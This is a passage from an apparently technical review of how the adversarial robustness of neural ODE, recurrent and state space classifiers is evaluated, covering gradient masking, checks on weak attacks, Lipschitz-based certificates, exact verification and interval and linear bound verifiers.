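Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues, in *On the Robustness to Adversarial Examples of Neural ODE Image Classifiers*, had studied solver tolerance a year earlier and reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a network consisting mostly of one ODE block on CIFAR-10, then changed only the tolerance of its Dopri5-type solver. The success rates are for PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01:

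| Tolerance | Error without attack | PGD success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9.1% | 73% |
| 0.001 | 9.2% | 68% |
| 0.01 | 9.3% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10.6% | 35% |
| 1 | 11.3% | 28% |

PGD succeeded on 81% of the photographs against an ordinary residual network. Carrara and colleagues suggest that a less precise solver blurs the decision boundaries and dampens the perturbation. They support this by showing that attacked and original images produce more similar internal states at high tolerance.

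Gradient masking would also produce the same table. PGD ran for at most 10 steps, each as large as the whole perturbation budget, so the search was coarse. The comparison of internal states used perturbations computed at each tolerance, so a poorly optimized perturbation at high tolerance would also have changed the state less. If the attack used the adjoint method, which the study describes for training, a loose tolerance would also have made the backward pass less accurate. Carrara and colleagues left CW to future work, but CW's success against SOBlock makes masking the more likely explanation here too.

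The weights are the same at every tolerance, so an attacker can compute perturbations at a tolerance of 0.0001 and test them on the network at a tolerance of 1. If they succeed on much more than 28% of the photographs, bad gradients caused the low success rate.

### Checks for a weak attack

Adding more steps and restarts is the easiest check, and it revealed most of the problem on the ODE network. On SOBlock, however, fifty times as many steps lowered accuracy by only 8 points, which could easily be mistaken for convergence. Changing the loss is almost as easy and would probably have revealed more.

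A gradient-free attack such as SPSA tests whether backpropagation is causing PGD's low success rate. If the attack succeeds where PGD failed, the PGD result is unreliable. A failure is hard to interpret, because the attack's random gradient estimates become noisier as the sequence gets longer.

AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, combines several of these checks. It runs four attacks and counts an input as robust only if all of them fail:

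1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss
2. Auto-PGD with the rescaled margin loss
3. FAB, the improved relative of DeepFool
4. Square Attack, a random search without gradients that changes square patches of an image and keeps the changes that help

AutoAttack found errors that PGD had missed on Mamba, but it needs care on sequences. Its first three attacks backpropagate through the network, so wrong solver gradients weaken all three. The rescaled margin loss needs a third-highest score, so it is undefined for two-class tasks such as separating normal from abnormal heartbeats, where an evaluator can use the plain margin loss instead. The fourth attack, Square Attack, perturbs square patches of an image. When a digit is fed in pixel by pixel, a patch becomes several short runs of pixels, 28 steps apart. For a natural time series, a block of consecutive steps would make more sense.

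If a network uses an adaptive solver, an attacker can build a copy with the same weights that takes many small fixed steps instead. Backpropagation gives exact gradients for the copy, and its outputs should be close to the original's if the original solver is reasonably accurate. The attacker computes the perturbation on the copy and then tests it on the original.

Finally, accuracy should collapse when the budget is very large. With ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every pixel of any digit the same grey. The network must classify these identical images the same way, so it can be right on at most 11.35% of the MNIST test set, the share of the most common digit. With ε = 1, the attacker can replace one digit with another, and robust accuracy should be 0%. An attack that leaves accuracy above these limits is failing. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the PGD attack of Carrara and colleagues succeeded on 96%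 of digits with a strict tolerance but only 65% with a tolerance of 1, so a test at ε = 0.5 would have helped show whether the attack was failing.

### Certified bounds from a Lipschitz constant

Dividing the score gap by its Lipschitz constant, as described earlier, gives a certified bound. A similar bound uses the constant L of the whole list of scores under the ℓ2 norm. If m is the gap between the two highest scores, Ehrhardt and colleagues show that the answer can't change as long as

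‖δ‖₂ < m / (2L)

The factor of 2 covers the case where the highest score falls by L‖δ‖₂ and another rises by the same amount. This is slightly pessimistic because L‖δ‖₂ bounds the ℓ2 norm of the change in all the scores together, so √2 can replace the 2.

In the three-step model with a final tanh, a certificate and an attack bracket the margin. With inputs five times as large as before, the final state is 1.5 and the output is tanh(1.5) = 0.905. The state changes by at most 1.146 per unit of perturbation, and tanh never amplifies a change, so L = 1.146. For a classifier whose prediction is the sign of a single number, the certified radius is the output divided by L, or 0.79. DeepFool returned a perturbation of norm 4.37. The true margin is 1.31, between these two values.

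Shrinking DeepFool's perturbation, as before, lowers the upper limit of this bracket to 1.31. Leaving out the final tanh changes none of the network's answers but raises the lower limit, the certified radius, to 1.5 / 1.146 = 1.31, which is exact. A certified radius therefore depends on how one writes the network's output as well as on how robust the network is.

The main difficulty is finding a good value of L. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid one, but over hundreds of updates the product can be enormous, even if no real perturbation grows at every step.

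#### A tighter constant for recurrent networks

Hamelbeck and Schiffer avoid this product by considering all the steps together. Their method, RNN-SDP, unrolls the network and compares two runs with different inputs. For each tanh unit, let Δv be the difference in what enters the unit and Δφ the difference in what leaves it. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so

Δφ · (Δv − Δφ) ≥ 0

The goal is to prove that ‖Δy‖² ≤ ρ‖Δu‖², where Δy is the difference in the final output and Δu the difference in the inputs and the initial state. RNN-SDP looks for weights λ_i ≥ 0 for which

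‖Δy‖² − ρ‖Δu‖² + Σ λ_i Δφ_i (Δv_i − Δφ_i) ≤ 0

holds for all possible differences. Every term in the sum is at least zero for the real network, so the rest of the expression can't be positive. The smallest ρ that works gives the bound L = √ρ. Finding it is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem with no false local optima.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested the method on 100 RNNs trained to predict water levels in three connected tanks. They estimated a lower limit on L by using gradient ascent to search for pairs of inputs with the largest ratio of output change to input change. The certified value exceeded this limit by less than 1% for one-step sequences and by about 30% for long ones, up to 100 steps. Random sampling with ten million pairs gave a much lower estimate than gradient ascent, especially on long sequences, so sampling can make a network look less sensitive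 than it is.

If L were overestimated by 30%, a classifier's certified radius would be 23% smaller. The gap between the certified radius and the smallest successful attack could be wider, because L describes the most sensitive inputs anywhere and a given digit may lie in a less sensitive region. The tank networks are also an easy case. Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained them until the norm of W was below 1, and sensitivity levelled off after about ten steps, so earlier inputs soon have little effect. For an RNN with 128 units that reads 784 pixels, the matrix in the optimisation problem would have about 101,000 rows, far too many for a general-purpose solver.

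### How wide the gap can be

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed exact robustness results for several image networks, which can be used to measure the error of both attacks and certified bounds. The networks use ReLU units, which output either their input or zero. The method represents these two cases with a binary variable for each unit, and a solver then either finds an adversarial input or proves that none exists.

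The table gives the error rates of four networks with the same architecture, each trained on MNIST to be certifiable at the stated ℓ∞ budget. The last column counts every digit that the best earlier method could not certify.

| Budget | Errors found by PGD | Exact error | Errors not ruled out by earlier certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
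| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

At a perturbation budget of 0.1, PGD missed very few errors. At 0.4, it underestimated the error rate by about 10 percentage points, while the earlier certificates overestimated it by about 14. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was most likely to miss a digit whose true margin was close to the budget. Certificates did worse on networks that had not been trained for certification. In a separate comparison of small networks, the best certified ℓ∞ radius was on average less than half the true margin.

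The exact method doesn't apply to tanh or sigmoid units, so it can't be used on LSTMs, GRUs or the Lipschitz RNN. A ReLU network with 128 units and 98 steps would unroll to 12,544 units, well below the 100,000 in the largest network the solver handled. But the number of units that a perturbation could switch on or off matters more than the total, and in a recurrent network that number probably grows from step to step as the uncertainty accumulates.

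### Lyapunov exponents as a local measure

A finite-time Lyapunov exponent measures how fast neighbouring states separate along one particular path. For a network that starts from input x and runs for time T, the largest exponent is

λ(T, x) = (1/T) · ln ‖∂h(T)/∂x‖₂

The norm is the largest factor by which the network stretches a tiny change to x. A small perturbation of norm r can therefore grow to about r · exp(λT). With T = 10, the growth factor is about 1.6 for λ = 0.05 and 148 for λ = 0.5.

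The derivative is the same product of Jacobians that an attacker computes by backpropagation, so the exponent has the same limitations as the attack. It is accurate only for tiny changes and gives no lower limit on the margin. In the formula above, all of the input arrives at the start, but an RNN receives new input at every step, so an evaluator would need to compute how much a change at each step grows by the end.

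Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, calculated these exponents for neural ODEs that separate two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. The largest exponents formed a ridge that closely followed the decision boundary. This is expected, because the network has to push apart neighbouring points on opposite sides of the boundary. A low exponent at one point therefore does not guarantee safety, since the ridge may be close by.

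They then added a penalty to the training loss for exponents above 0.05. Penalising the whole time interval changed the decision boundary very little, because the final linear layer could compensate by rescaling the smaller differences. Penalising only the early part of the interval (the first 2 of 10 time units in one network and the first 6 in another) widened the band in which the network's output is uncertain, and took less computation.

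Kuehn and Wöhrer conclude that the early penalty improves adversarial robustness, but they did not report success rates for any attack. A wider band of low-confidence predictions means fewer confident errors near the decision boundary, but it does not necessarily move the boundary, so the distance to the nearest error could stay the same. Running PGD with a margin loss on the models with and without the penalty would show whether the margins grew.

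### Verifiers for recurrent networks

A verifier tries to certify a particular input without first finding a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. The simplest kind, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of each perturbed input value and calculates a range that must contain each state, and finally each score. If the lower bound on the predicted class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, the prediction is certified.

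Intervals lose information when a network rotates its state. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give the example of a state with two entries and the update matrix

U = [0.6, 0.6; −0.6, 0.6]

Each update rotates the state and shrinks it by 15%, so a perturbation of at most ε per step shifts the state by at most 4.7ε. But the interval method encloses the rotated box in a new upright one at every step, and the box grows by 20% each time. After 98 steps, the calculated limit on each entry is about 140 million times ε. Antisymmetric networks also rotate their state, so interval bounds are likely to fail on them even if the networks are robust.

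Gated networks have the same problem. Xie and Alanwar trained LSTMs and GRUs on film reviews and measured Lyapunov exponents, which are exponential growth rates, for both real disturbances and the intervals. For the typical review, real disturbances shrank while the intervals grew at a rate of 0.16 to 0.84 per word. Even at the lowest rate, an interval grows by a factor of almost nine million over 100 words. When only one word's vector was uncertain, the certified radius was more than 8,000 times smaller if that word came 16 steps earlier. At 128 steps, intervals certified nothing.

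CROWN, which bounds each quantity with linear functions of the input, did much better. On every review tested, the radius it certified for a word 64 steps away was at least a tenth of the radius for an adjacent word. But each bound took about 160 to 180 seconds to compute.

In Mamba and in state space models with real decay rates, every update multiplies each state by a number between 0 and 1. There is no rotation, so the recurrence doesn't loosen the intervals further, but the calculation within each step still does. In normally trained models with such recurrences, intervals overestimated how much the score gap shrank by factors from about 500 to 178,000. When an attacker could replace words with synonyms, intervals certified none of the reviews and attacks left about 50% accuracy, so the true robust accuracy of those models could be anywhere between 0% and about 50%.

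#### Splitting the uncertain units

Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, start from linear bounds and tighten them where they are loosest. Linear bounds are loose for a ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative, and the recurrence carries the error into all later steps. Their verifier splits the problem into a positive and a negative case, so that the unit is exactly linear in each, and certifies the input if both cases pass. For tanh units, it can choose the split point that makes the bounds tightest. Because the number of cases can double with every split, the verifier splits only the units that appear to influence the answer most, starting with the earliest steps.

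For each of 50 inputs, Lin and Hong raised the budget in steps of 0.001 until the linear bounds failed, then tried splitting at that budget. For a network with 128 ReLU units, splitting recovered the certificate for 25 of the 50 photographs when they were read in 8 steps, and for 4 when they were read in 32. For LSTMs with 8 units, it recovered 38 of 49 failures on digits read in two steps and 15 of 50 on digits read in seven. A recovery may extend the certified radius by as little as 0.001, so these counts don't measure how much tighter the bounds became.

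Lin and Hong stress that a failed verification means "unknown" and is not evidence that the input is vulnerable. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) addresses another source of looseness, the product of a sigmoid gate and a tanh value in an LSTM, which its verifier DeepPrism bounds more tightly. Lin and Hong tested networks that read at most 45 steps, and LSTMs that read at most 7, so certifying the 98-step and 784-step digits is still far from feasible.

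#### Training a network to be certifiable

Training can also make the bounds tighter. After Xie and Alanwar trained state space and similar models on interval bounds, intervals overestimated the drop in the score gap by a factor of only about 2. One of these models was a simplified GRU whose gate depends only on the input, not the previous state. It was trained on a bound that covers contexts of any length, with a cap on how long each state could retain information. It classified 83.7% of unaltered reviews correctly. For 72.2% of reviews, its prediction was certified against synonym swaps, however many times a fixed passage of neutral text was repeated before the review.

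The cap again shortened the networks' memory. After 4,096 words of neutral text, the capped networks' state held no detectable trace of the review. In a separate task that required longer memory, the cap had to be about twice the required span to keep both the certificates and most of the accuracy.
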